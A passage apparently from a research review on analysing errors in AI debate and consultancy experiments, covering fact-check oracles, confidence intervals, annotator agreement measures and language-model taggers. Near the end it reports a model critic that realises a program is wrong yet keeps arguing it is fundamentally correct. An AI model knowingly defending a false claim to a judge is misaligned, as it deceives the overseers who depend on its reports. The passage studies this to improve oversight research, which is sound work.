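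A small experiment on limited verification used it to investigate a surprising result. The experimenter had a language model write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, producing 318 transcripts. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It couldn't see the description of the world, but it could check a limited number of factual claims with an oracle, another model that could see the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

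One would expect fact-checks to help. Instead, both judges did worse with a few checks than with none:

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 1.9% wrong | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8B model | 18.6% wrong | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

(With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but on only 39 debates.)

To find out why, the experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. This happened in two main ways. In the first, the judge checked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no", which damaged the honest side's case. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have replied "not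 addressed" instead of "no". In the second, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and wrongly took this as support for the dishonest debater's answer.

Misleading denials accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's changed verdicts, and irrelevant confirmations for about 80% of the smaller judge's. A better oracle would prevent many of the misleading denials, but reducing irrelevant confirmations would require a judge that picks better claims to check and reasons better about the replies.

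Both verdicts concern the same transcript, so neither the question nor the debaters' skill can explain the change, as they could if one set of wrong debates were compared with a different set of right ones. Chance can still explain some of it, because the judge models ran with a setting that makes their output slightly random. A judge might change its verdict on a second reading even without any checks. Judging every transcript twice with no checks would show how often this happens.

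Reading only the verdicts that got worse also leaves out those that got better, though the percentages limit how many there can be. The larger judge got 6 debates wrong without checks and 30 wrong with two checks, so between 24 and 30 of its verdicts got worse and at most 6 got better. The smaller judge's errors rose from 59 to 83, so the checks might have spoiled 24 verdicts and repaired none, or spoiled 60 and repaired 36. In the second case, a researcher would want to know what the useful checks had in common before removing them.

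Verdicts by people are harder to pair because a person can't judge a debate afresh after reading it once. Researchers can instead give the same transcript to different judges, or compare separate debates on the same question. Michael and colleagues ran several debates on some of their questions, originally to measure how much outcomes vary. Any of these questions with both a right and a wrong verdict would provide a useful pair, although the two debates would differ in their speeches as well as their judge.

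### How far two dozen transcripts can go

Suppose that the 24 wrong debates are a random sample from a much larger number that the same experiment could have produced. A confidence interval then gives a range of plausible values for the share in that larger number. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small counts. If k of n transcripts carry a tag and p = k/n, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

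where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The four most common tags in the New York University debates come out like this:

| Tag | Wrong debates | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 11 of 24 | 46% | 28% to 65% |
| Judge inattentive | 9 of 24 | 38% | 21% to 57% |
| Judge misled by intuition | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| Judge ended too early | 6 of 24 | 25% | 12% to 45% |

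The intervals overlap so much that the order of the tags is uncertain. Because the same debate can carry two tags, a proper test compares how many debates have each of the top two tags without the other, rather than checking whether the intervals overlap. If every debate tagged for inattention also had the evidence tag, those counts would be 2 for evidence and 0 for inattention. If no debate had both tags, they would be 11 and 9. An exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.5 for both splits and every split in between, so it doesn't distinguish the difference from chance. If an annotator replaced the evidence tag with the inattention tag on a single debate, the two tags would tie at ten each.

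A larger sample could settle the order. If the true shares were 46% and 38% and the tags occurred independently, researchers would need about 550 debates that the judges got wrong for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the judges' 84% accuracy, they would have to run about 3,500 debates to get that many.

The judge's logic caused 11 of 12 errors on ProntoQA (interval 65% to 99%) and 1 of 12 on TruthfulQA (interval 1% to 35%). These intervals are far apart, so even this small sample supports the contrast between the tasks well, though the figure for each task is rough.

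Ratios are more uncertain than shares because the numerator and denominator are both estimates. If, hypothetically, 13 correct debates ended after one round, the ratio would be 2.5, with an approximate 95% interval from just above 1 to almost 6. If 32 did, the ratio would be 1, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.2. Even with all 154 debates tagged, a researcher might not be able to tell a harmless habit from one that doubles the risk of a mistake.

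All these intervals assume that the debates are independent, but they weren't entirely, because Michael and colleagues used several questions from each story and drew on only 19 participants as debaters and judges. They found no clear sign that the story or question largely determined whether a verdict was correct. Accuracy varied a lot between judges, however. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The wrong verdicts therefore came disproportionately from the other half, and one or two careless people could account for much of the inattention. Researchers can allow for this by treating each judge's debates as a group when they calculate the interval, which will usually make it wider.

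None of this covers mistakes in the tagging itself, whether by people or by language models. A Wilson interval takes every tag as correct.

### What to record for later coding

Much of what annotators need is easy to save during an experiment but impossible to recover afterwards. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose a standard record with three linked parts: the turns in order with each speaker's role, the evidence with its source and excerpt, and the verdict with the judge's written reasons. They also want researchers to note the judge's expertise and, for model debaters, the prompts. They observe that existing datasets rarely hold all of this together. Under their proposal, the judge gives reasons at the end of the debate, which is too late for some tags. In the Pashkov debate, for example, the sign of inattention appears two messages before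 the judge's final message, which mentions only the evidence that decided the matter.

For the kinds of coding discussed so far, a fuller list would be:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The judge's probabilities and reasons at every turn, before anyone reveals the answer | Finding the speech that changed the judge's mind, and telling inattention from a bad inference |
| Who ended the debate, and whether another round was available | Applying "ended too early" only where the judge had a choice |
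| The full source text and the position of each quotation | Tagging selective quotation and withheld evidence |
| The judge's answer without the debate, from the same model or from a comparable person | Separating mistakes that the debate introduced from those it failed to correct |
| Every fact-check and its reply | Separating a wrong reply from a wrong conclusion |
| Codes for the judge, debaters, question and story | Calculating intervals that allow for related debates |
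| Model versions, prompts and randomness settings | Judging the same transcript again |
| All transcripts with correct verdicts, and the rule for choosing which to tag | Calculating base rates |

The judge's reasons need the most care, because collecting them can affect the debate. In the New York University format, the debaters read the judge's comments and probabilities and adapt to them. The judges knew this, and in feedback sessions participants advised one another to hide their frustration and to confront a consultant with a story that supported the opposite answer, to provoke a revealing reply. An annotator could mistake such a message for the judge's sincere opinion. A note from the judge at each turn, hidden from the debaters, would be better evidence of the judge's reasons.

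The order in which a model judge gives its verdict and its reasons can affect both. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to explain their reasoning before answering, accuracy tended to fall or stay about the same. They suspected that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better arguments from the debaters. Asking for reasons first can therefore produce different mistakes from the ones the researchers wanted to explain. Asking for them afterwards can't change the verdict, but the judge may make up reasons to fit it. Running the judge both ways on the same transcript takes little extra work, and an annotator can put more trust in the stated reasons where the two verdicts agree.

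## Measuring whether annotators agree

When an error table lists "judge inattentive" for 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, readers assume that another careful annotator would have tagged mostly the same debates. Researchers can test this by having two or more people tag the same transcripts separately and measuring how often they agree.

The two main error analyses of debates, by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, don't appear to report how well annotators agreed on the tags. Khan and colleagues, whose tags cover 161 wrong verdicts, did use agreement to choose judges. They cut 30 candidates to 21 partly by how well the candidates agreed with one another, which let them avoid selecting judges by the correct answers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, four authors carried out the error analysis. All four also debated and judged in the experiment, so some of them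 may have tagged debates in which they took part.

The study's feedback forms could partly fill the gap, because the judge and both debaters separately rated some of the same things, such as how well the debaters answered each other and how sound the judge's reasoning was. If the released data include these ratings, anyone could calculate how closely the three agreed. That would help assess tags such as "lack of clash", which marks a debater's failure to respond to the other side. Neutral annotators might agree more closely than the participants did, since a debater who has just lost has a reason to find fault with the judge.

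### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators each decide whether a tag applies to n transcripts. Both apply it to a of them and neither applies it to d. Percent agreement is the share of transcripts on which they made the same decision:

P₀ = (a + d) / n

Some of that agreement would occur even if both annotators tagged at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

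Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of transcripts that the first and second annotators tagged, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each had assigned as many tags as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

The table below gives two invented cases, each with 24 transcripts. The common tag might be "judge inattentive" and the rare one "debate is confusing".

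| | Common tag | Rare tag |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators apply the tag | 6 | 0 |
| Only the first applies it | 3 | 1 |
| Only the second applies it | 3 | 1 |
| Neither applies it | 12 | 22 |
| Percent agreement | 75% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Each annotator puts the common tag on 9 of the 24 transcripts, or 0.375. Chance agreement is therefore 0.375² + 0.625² = 0.53. Observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47. For the rare tag, chance agreement is (1/24)² + (23/24)² = 0.920 and observed agreement is 0.917, so kappa is slightly below zero. Percent agreement makes the rare tag look more reliable than the common one, although the annotators never put it on the same transcript.

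Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the annotators' tags were pooled and reassigned at random. With two annotators and no missing data, it is close to kappa.

Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of transcripts that the annotators tagged. This assumes that annotators guess on only some transcripts, and on very few when almost every transcript gets the same answer. For the rare tag, estimated chance agreement is 8% under AC1 and 92% under kappa. The AC1 of 0.91 is fair evidence that both annotators think debates are hardly ever confusing, but it is no evidence that they can recognise a confusing debate.

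The right measure also depends on how the annotators worked. If a transcript can carry several tags, it is simplest to treat each tag as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa for each. Alpha can also compare whole sets of tags, counting partly overlapping sets as a smaller disagreement than sets with no tags in common. Alpha is the natural choice when some annotators skipped some transcripts, because it can use every transcript that at least two annotators tagged, whereas Cohen's kappa needs two annotators who both tagged everything.

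Marked spans need a different measure of agreement, because two annotators may highlight different but overlapping words of the same clipped quotation. Researchers often use gamma, which pairs up the annotators' spans and counts differences in both position and label. Alpha also has a version for spans.

### Why each tag needs its own figure

Michael and colleagues' list has 14 categories that can apply to debates. Applying them to 24 wrong debates takes 336 yes-or-no decisions, and the published percentages imply that only 58 were "yes". Two annotators who assigned each category at random, at its published frequency, would still agree on about 75% of the decisions. An overall agreement of 80% would therefore be poor.

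A single overall agreement figure also doesn't show which tags are unreliable. Two annotators should almost always agree on whether a debate ended after one round, but much less often on whether a false intuition misled the judge. A researcher who wants to train judges to resist their intuitions needs to know how reliable the false-intuition tag is.

For rare tags, even a separate kappa means little. In the invented case, kappa would have risen from −0.04 to 0.65 if the first annotator had also tagged the transcript that the second one picked. Eight of the 14 tags in the New York University debates occur in three debates or fewer, and for those a table of the four counts would be more informative than any coefficient. Kappa is uncertain for common tags too. With 24 transcripts, a rough 95% interval around a kappa of 0.47 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

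The choice of coefficient also matters with real data. In *Flee the Flaw*, Robbani, Reisert and colleagues (2024) had two experts annotate 400 fallacious arguments of four types. The experts knew each argument's type and chose which of five templates described the flaw in its reasoning.

| Type of fallacy | Alpha | AC1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dilemma (offering two options when there are more) | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
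| Fallacy of credibility | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| False causality | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Faulty generalisation | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The gap is widest for false dilemmas, where the annotators hardly ever used one of the templates. The two measures diverge when the distribution is this uneven. Robbani and colleagues also give an average alpha of 0.54, although the plain mean of the four values is about 0.49. They may have pooled all the arguments before calculating it. Either average hides how much better the annotators agreed on false causality than on faulty generalisation. In 60% of the disagreements about faulty generalisation, one annotator filled in a template and the other decided that none fitted.

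### Evidence from fallacy annotation

Without agreement figures for debate errors, fallacy annotation is the closest substitute. Its annotators also have to decide what is wrong with an argument, and the fault is often something the speaker left out.

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) reviews several earlier results. Goffredo and colleagues, who annotated American political debates, obtained alphas between 0.46 and 0.60 on a subset of fallacies. In a study of Reddit posts whose annotators looked for one fallacy at a time, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy. The highest agreement, a kappa of 0.79, came from a study whose annotators judged only whether a comment attacked the person instead of the argument.

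In *MISSCI*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to tagging debates about a hidden text. Their annotators read fact-checking articles about health claims that misrepresent a scientific paper, wrote out each false step needed to get from the paper to the claim, and labelled the fallacy in it. The alpha for these labels was 0.52, but it covers only the 253 steps, out of 435 in the finished dataset, that at least two annotators had found. On the arguments that all three annotators completed, each found an average of 72.5% of the final list of steps.

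Debate researchers should therefore report separately how often annotators notice the same omission and how often they give it the same label, such as "withheld evidence", once they have noticed it. An alpha for the labels alone would leave out every omission that only one annotator noticed.

Authors also describe similar values in different words. Helwe and colleagues call alphas of 0.46 to 0.60 moderate, while Robbani and colleagues call 0.54 high, even though their annotators did not have to identify the type of fallacy. The alpha value and a description of what the annotators had to decide are a better guide than labels like "moderate" or "high".

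The same task can also produce very different agreement figures. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) studied enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Annotators decided whether each of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration left out a premise, a conclusion, or neither. The guidelines stayed the same, but the three annotators varied across batches of about 185 tweets.

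| Annotators | Percent agreement in each batch | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 91.0%, 85.7% | 0.75, 0.69 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 80.5%, 72.8%, 74.8% | 0.54, 0.38, 0.32 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 56.8%, 51.9% | 0.28, 0.22 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the variation to who annotated. The batches contained different tweets, which could have mattered too, but all five people also annotated one shared set of 186. There, annotators 1, 2 and 3 again agreed closely with one another, with kappas of up to 0.80, and less well with the other two. The membership of the team can't be the whole explanation, because alpha for annotators 2, 3 and 4 still ranged from 0.32 to 0.54. (Their last two batches also show why percent agreement is a poor guide: the batch with the higher percentage had the lower alpha.)

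Agreement in a debate study with one small team of annotators could have fallen anywhere in such a range. If the four New York University researchers had reported an alpha of 0.7, it would have measured agreement among four people who had spent months debating and judging together. Outsiders using the same list of categories might agree much less.

Agreement also depends on how finely the scheme divides its categories. When Pastor and Oostdijk merged missing premises and missing conclusions into a single category, alpha rose from 0.45 to 0.52 across the batches and from 0.28 to 0.39 in one of the weakest. Annotators often agreed that something was missing but not on which part. Debate annotators may likewise agree that the judge was at fault but disagree about whether the cause was inattention or intuition. A study could then support a claim about judge errors as a group but not a ranking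 of the individual errors.

### Treating disagreement as a faulty codebook

One reading of these figures is that each transcript has a correct set of tags, and annotators miss it because the definitions are vague or the annotators are careless. If so, the solution is to rewrite the definitions, train the annotators, and settle the remaining differences by adjudication, in which another person or a discussion decides the final tag.

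Rewriting the guidelines can improve agreement a great deal. Pastor and Oostdijk had three students annotate four small sets of tweets, with a discussion after each set. On the simpler question of whether anything was missing, alpha was 0.02 on the first set, barely above chance. The students then had to write out the premises and conclusion of every argument, which made their reasoning comparable. The guidelines also defined more precisely which topics counted before the students annotated the third set, where alpha was 0.45. A debate codebook could similarly require anyone who applies "honest debater left out key evidence" to copy out the missing passage. Otherwise two annotators can choose the same tag while thinking of different passages, which still counts as agreement in kappa.

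On the fourth set, alpha fell back to 0.31. Pastor and Oostdijk noticed that one student's work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and left that student out of the main project. But on the fourth set that student agreed closely with one of the others (a kappa of 0.75), so disagreement with the third student must explain much of the low three-way alpha. The two who agreed could still both be wrong, since two people can share a misunderstanding.

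Tiredness is a more ordinary cause of error. Annotators in the main project, who were reading tweets, found that their work got worse after about two hours a day. A debate in the New York University study is much longer than a tweet, at about 1,000 words, and the annotator may have to check it against a story several times as long.

Researchers should measure agreement before adjudication, which produces a single set of tags. In a study of propaganda in news articles that Helwe and colleagues review, gamma was 0.26 when annotators worked separately and 0.60 after they had reconciled their differences. They reached the higher figure by talking, so a new pair of annotators might start again at 0.26. Pastor and Oostdijk had two more people check every tweet with the existing annotations in front of them. These checkers agreed with the original annotators more often than the original annotators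 agreed with one another, because choosing between existing answers is easier than starting from nothing. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore calculated alpha from the original annotations alone. Researchers also need new transcripts to test a revised codebook, since the annotators have already discussed the old ones.

If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, those mistakes obscure differences between debates with wrong verdicts and debates with correct ones. Suppose the judge is inattentive in 40% of debates with wrong verdicts and 10% of those with correct verdicts, a ratio of 4. An annotator who catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly tags 10% of the other debates will report 38% and 17%. The first percentage is almost right, but the ratio has dropped to 2.2, which would make inattention look like a much weaker warning sign than it is.

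### Accepting more than one label

Annotators may also disagree because some transcripts support several labels equally well. Helwe and colleagues give the example of someone who argues that a candidate won the last New Hampshire primary and will therefore win the next one. One annotator may call this false causality because they think the first victory has no effect on the next. Another may call it causal oversimplification because they think winning does help, by making the candidate better known, but that the argument ignores every other factor. More training could get both annotators to choose the same label, but only by making one of them give up a reasonable opinion.

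The MAFALDA scheme gives each passage a set of acceptable labels, and an answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. If the set includes "no fallacy", leaving the passage untagged is also correct. If a passage contains two separate fallacies, the scheme lists it twice, and a complete answer must include both.

Debate codebooks need the same distinction. In the lighthouse debate, the judge stopped early and the debater for A left out the barrel, so both tags belong on the transcript. But suppose the debater had mentioned the barrel in half a sentence, in the middle of a long passage about raiders, and the judge had ignored it. Michael and colleagues define inattention as failing to catch a clear argument by the honest debater. An annotator who finds the half-sentence clear will blame the judge, and one who finds it buried will blame the debater for using the evidence badly. These tags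 are alternatives, because the half-sentence can't be both clear and unclear.

The dispute matters because these two tags are the most common in the New York University debates, and the problems they mark need different remedies. If annotators can reasonably disagree about what counts as clear, the data may not show which problem is more common.

Researchers can still report a range. In the invented example of the common tag, each annotator tags 9 of the 24 transcripts, so both would publish the same figure of 38%. But both tag only 6 of the same transcripts, and at least one of them tags 12. If all six disputed tags are defensible, inattention contributed to between 25% and 50% of the mistakes, and a claim that it was the leading cause would have to hold across that whole range. If the disputed tags are errors, adjudication could in principle narrow the range to a single number.

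Glockner and colleagues also allow alternatives, which they call interchangeable fallacies. One claim in their dataset applies a finding about the virus's spike protein to COVID-19 vaccines. The false step that completes the argument could be a failure to distinguish two things called "spike protein" (ambiguity) or an assumption that the two behave alike (false equivalence). They point out that the label becomes clear only after someone has written the false step in particular words. For some debates, the label may similarly depend on how the annotator words the explanation of the judge's mistake.

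If a scheme accepts enough alternative labels, every annotator is right and the annotations can't support any claim about causes. Glockner and colleagues limited the alternatives. Their 435 false steps have 550 accepted fallacies in total, so nearly three quarters of the steps have only one. A debate study that accepts alternatives should publish the same two counts.

Pastor and Oostdijk offer some evidence that disagreement among annotators carries information. They trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities that reflected how the annotators had split. The second model identified 71% of the test tweets that had a missing premise or conclusion, and the first identified 61%. The difference is only about five tweets, and the models also had different training objectives, so they treat the result as preliminary.

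Researchers can help tell the two readings apart by giving annotators a few of the same transcripts again some weeks after the first round, without their earlier tags. Annotators who contradict their own earlier tags need a clearer codebook or a shorter working day. If two annotators each repeat their own tags but still disagree with each other, they are probably applying different but stable standards, such as different ideas of what makes an argument clear. The researchers can then either write one standard into the codebook and state that the percentages depend on it, or keep both labels.

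## Tagging transcripts with language models

A few experts don't have time to annotate thousands of transcripts, so some researchers use a tagger, a language model that assigns tags following instructions in its prompt. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had two people code 140 conversations and a tagger code all 3,563. In these conversations, which resemble consultancy, an adviser (usually a language model but sometimes another participant) argued for an assigned, often false answer to a question about science, logic or probability.

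### From codebook to prompt

The codebook entry for selective quotation is already close to a prompt, but a prompt also needs a closed list of allowed tags. Without one, a model may tag the same thing as "clipped quote" in one transcript and "missing context" in the next. Jones and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separate lists of tags for the listener's responses, the adviser's methods of persuasion and the adviser's deceptions. Each tag had a brief definition with sample phrases. They told the model to tag only what was clearly present and significant, and to reply in JSON, which other programs can read.

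A closed list of tags can miss behaviour that isn't on it. One tag marked advisers who gave up their assigned answer during the conversation. While checking it, the researchers noticed that some advisers had never argued for their assigned answer, and that the tag caught only about a third of these cases. They added a tag for this behaviour and found it in 9.1% of conversations with a human adviser and 3.5% of those with a model adviser.

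A tag's definition can also partly determine the results. The list of deceptions includes repeating the assigned claim when it is false and urging the listener to pick an option "when misleading". An adviser who only states the assigned answer can therefore get a deception tag if the answer is false, but not if it is true. Model advisers made false statements in 94% of conversations when they had a false answer to defend and 7% when they had a true one, but part of that gap results from the assignment itself.

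GPT-5.5 returned only the names of tags. A stricter prompt would ask for evidence with each tag, in a form that a program can check. For the lighthouse debate, the output for one tag might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tag | Selective quotation |
| Speaker and speech | Debater for B, opening speech |
| Quotation | "There was hardly a drop of oil left in the can." |
| Omitted text | "So she filled the lamp from the barrel." |
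| Claim that loses its support | Mara had run out of oil |

A program can confirm that the quoted sentence is in both the speech and the story, that the omitted sentence is only in the story, and that the two are no more than three sentences apart. It can't confirm that the omitted sentence ruins the argument, so people still have to check a sample. Some tags have no passage to copy. For "judge did not check the answer", researchers could instead prompt the model for the sentence in which the judge gives its main reason.

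Evidence passages may matter most for detailed tags. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models labelled whole debates without the evidence passages and structured records used in the study's main procedure. The models could sometimes recognise a broad category, such as a failure of consensus, but they did badly at tracing an error to a particular turn or deciding whether a later turn had repaired it. The test removed several parts of the procedure together, so it does not show how much the evidence passages alone contribute.

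The prompt also determines what information the tagger has. The GPT-5.5 prompt contains the conversation but no answer key, although a few of its sample phrases give answers away, such as the day on which a doubling sourdough starter half fills its jar. Otherwise, recognising a false statement depends on the model's knowledge of physics and probability. For a debate about a hidden text, the prompt should include the text but preferably not the verdict, for the same reason that a human annotator shouldn't see the verdict.

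### Testing the tagger against people

Researchers need human-labeled transcripts to improve the prompt and to measure how well the finished tagger works. If they use the same transcripts for both, they will overestimate its performance, because they will have chosen a prompt that suits those transcripts in particular.

Jones and colleagues used one set throughout. Two people coded it for 50 possible strategies, and six configurations of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, coded it too. The researchers kept the strategies with adequate agreement and merged 25 of them into 14 categories. They then compared prompts and models against the same human labels before settling on GPT-5.5. These are some of the agreement figures for the final categories:

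| Category | Kappa between the two people | Alpha for the two people and the tagger |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Appeals to authority | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Acknowledging the listener's point | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Conceding | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Misleading statements | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Alpha for three annotators is roughly the average of their three pairwise agreements, so the difference between the columns shows how the tagger compared with a person. On appeals to authority, the tagger agreed with the two people better than they agreed with each other. On acknowledging the listener's point, its agreement with them was probably about 0.45, well below the 0.63 between the two people. The researchers describe the tagger's agreement as comparable to that between people, which is fair overall but not true of every tag.

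The weakest category, "misleading statements", is also the closest to selective quotation. It includes true but irrelevant facts, omissions of crucial context, and real scientific principles that the adviser misapplied. The two people often disagreed about this category, so it is unclear whose labels even a better tagger should match. Jones and colleagues say they interpret it cautiously.

All 140 conversations came from the third of four experiments, in which the adviser was GPT-4.5. In the fourth, the adviser was GPT-5 or a person. People's messages had a median length of 56 characters, against 237 for GPT-5, and a tagger might well be less accurate on short, informal messages. When people argued for a true answer, the tagger found false statements in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for GPT-5. The researchers give convincing examples, including a claim that Mount Everest isn't even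 a mile tall, but they acknowledge that nobody tested the tagger on either kind of adviser, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) took 97 exchanges from American presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character, and had five language models write their own replies to the attacks. A single human expert and two models, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, then sorted replies into three categories: rebutting the attack, denying that it bears on the argument, or attacking the attacker's character. Kappa between the expert and the two models was 0.62 and 0.63. At the category frequencies reported, this means the expert and each model agreed on about four replies in five.

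Gajewska and colleagues used one human expert and two language models as annotators, and settled disagreements by majority vote with human oversight. The models could therefore outvote the expert whenever they made the same mistake. Both models had also written some of the replies they were sorting. The results don't show that they treated their own replies differently, but using other models as annotators would have ruled this out.

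Models can also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an experiment in which three judge models received the same answers and definitions of failure but disagreed about which specific failure had occurred. They had only the system's final response and the correct answer, so some of the disagreement may be due to missing evidence about how the system reached its response.

A 2025 project studied failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. Six experts helped to analyse seven systems on more than 200 tasks. The researchers repeatedly measured their own agreement and arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three groups, with a kappa of 0.88. They also built and validated a model annotator that applies the list. The kappa measures agreement among people who had worked on the definitions, so it is weak evidence of how well a model applies them. A debate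 study that follows this approach should report a separate figure for the model.

### Correcting a percentage for the tagger's errors

Agreement with people can be good while the tagger's percentages are badly wrong. To correct a percentage, researchers need two numbers from the test set. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tagger finds. Specificity is the share of the other transcripts that it correctly leaves untagged. The percentage it reports is then a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

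observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a tagger with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 tags 12% of debates as containing selective quotation. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 3%. In a set of 1,000 debates, about 29 would contain selective quotation, and the tagger would find 23 of them. It would also wrongly tag 97 of the other 971. About four out of five of its tags would be wrong, even though it would classify nearly 90% of the debates correctly.

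For a rare tag, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on specificity. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the same 12% would mean a true rate of about 9%. If it were 0.88, false alarms would account for all of the 12%. For common tags, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so the correction raises the rate. An observed 60% from the original tagger would mean a true rate of about 71%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the test set measures sensitivity and specificity. In a test set of 140 labelled debates, a tagger might find 11 of 14 real cases and wrongly tag 13 of the other 126. These results are close to the rates in the example, but the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. With sensitivity held at 0.8, an observed rate of 12% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 8%. The interval for sensitivity, from 0.52 to 0.92, adds more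 uncertainty.

For a rare tag, a manual check may work better than the formula. People can read all 120 tagged debates and a random sample of the 880 untagged ones, count the real cases in each group, and scale up the count from the sample to all 880. This measures the tagger's errors on the study's own transcripts, so nobody has to assume that it performs as it did on the test set.

Even without human labels, a very low count is some evidence that a tagger raises few false alarms. Jones and colleagues' tagger found no concessions in 702 conversations with GPT-5 as the adviser, so its false alarm rate for that tag must be very low in those conversations, probably under 0.5%. The count doesn't show whether the tagger missed any real concessions.

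### A tagger that nobody had checked

Elasky and colleagues used Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, to look into why a critic helped in only three of their five pairings. They had no human labels to use in a correction. Claude read the transcripts and answered a questionnaire about each one, including whether the judge had worked out the answer for itself, whether it had relied on what the participants said, and whether it had constructed an explanation for endorsing a wrong answer. The questions depended on whether the verdict was right, so the tagger wasn't blind to the outcome.

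The researchers grouped the resulting tags into four kinds of reasoning:

| Kind of reasoning | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does its own work, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule from the examples |
| Shortcut | Restates or defers to a participant's claims without doing that work |
| Frame inheritance | Accepts the proposer's rule or approach, and checks the answer only against that |
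| Rationalisation | Builds a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict |

When judges endorsed a wrong answer to a grid puzzle, 89% to 100% of the transcripts showed frame inheritance. On programming problems, judges in the two unsuccessful pairings took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of the cases where they endorsed a wrong answer. Rationalisation appeared in 67% to 100% of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer, but this range is less informative than it looks, because almost any judge who gives reasons for rejecting a correct answer fits the definition. The tag also has no base rate, because it can't apply to a correct verdict.

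The researchers added categories when new behaviour turned up during the review, but didn't have the older transcripts reviewed again. They expect this to make the rarer categories look slightly less common than they are. The distortion could be larger if the older transcripts came mainly from one format. For example, a category added after the consultancies had been reviewed would appear only in debates, even if judges did the same thing in both. The question about whether the judge did its own work was probably there from the start, so this problem should affect the main finding less than the finer categories.

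The tags for critics also need careful reading. These critics choose their own stance, so none is assigned a wrong answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues call any objection to a correct answer "fabricated", so the label covers critics who made a mistake as well as those who invented a flaw.

A critic can still defend something it doubts, because the rules forbid it to change its position. In one published transcript, the task is to write a program that builds a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. With two nodes the total is always 3, so the program should print "No" when asked for a total of 2, but the proposer's program prints "Yes". The critic tested this input, wrongly expected "Yes", and agreed that the program was correct. While preparing its next speech, it worked out that the answer should be "No" and that the program might be wrong. It then decided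 to keep its position and argue around the problem, and its speech called the program fundamentally correct.

An annotator who had only the speeches would see a false statement and no sign that the critic had doubts. The early test is also hard to tag because the critic itself traced the program, which fits the wording of "verification", but compared the output with the wrong expected answer. A questionnaire item on whether a participant did its own work should specify whether mistaken work counts.

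The finding about judges covers only correct verdicts, and the table shows how often the tagger found verification in them. "Opening only" means the judge saw the proposer's solution and, in debate, the critic's first assessment, but no later speeches.

| Judge | Task | Consultancy | Consultancy, opening only | Debate | Debate, opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
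| Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

For programming, the researchers chose about 20 questions for each type of right and wrong verdict by Qwen3.5-35B, and reviewed the same questions for the other two judges. As a result, Qwen3.5-35B got about half of the sampled questions wrong, although it was wrong in only 12% of its debates. The programming percentages come from an unusually difficult set of questions and might differ for an ordinary set.

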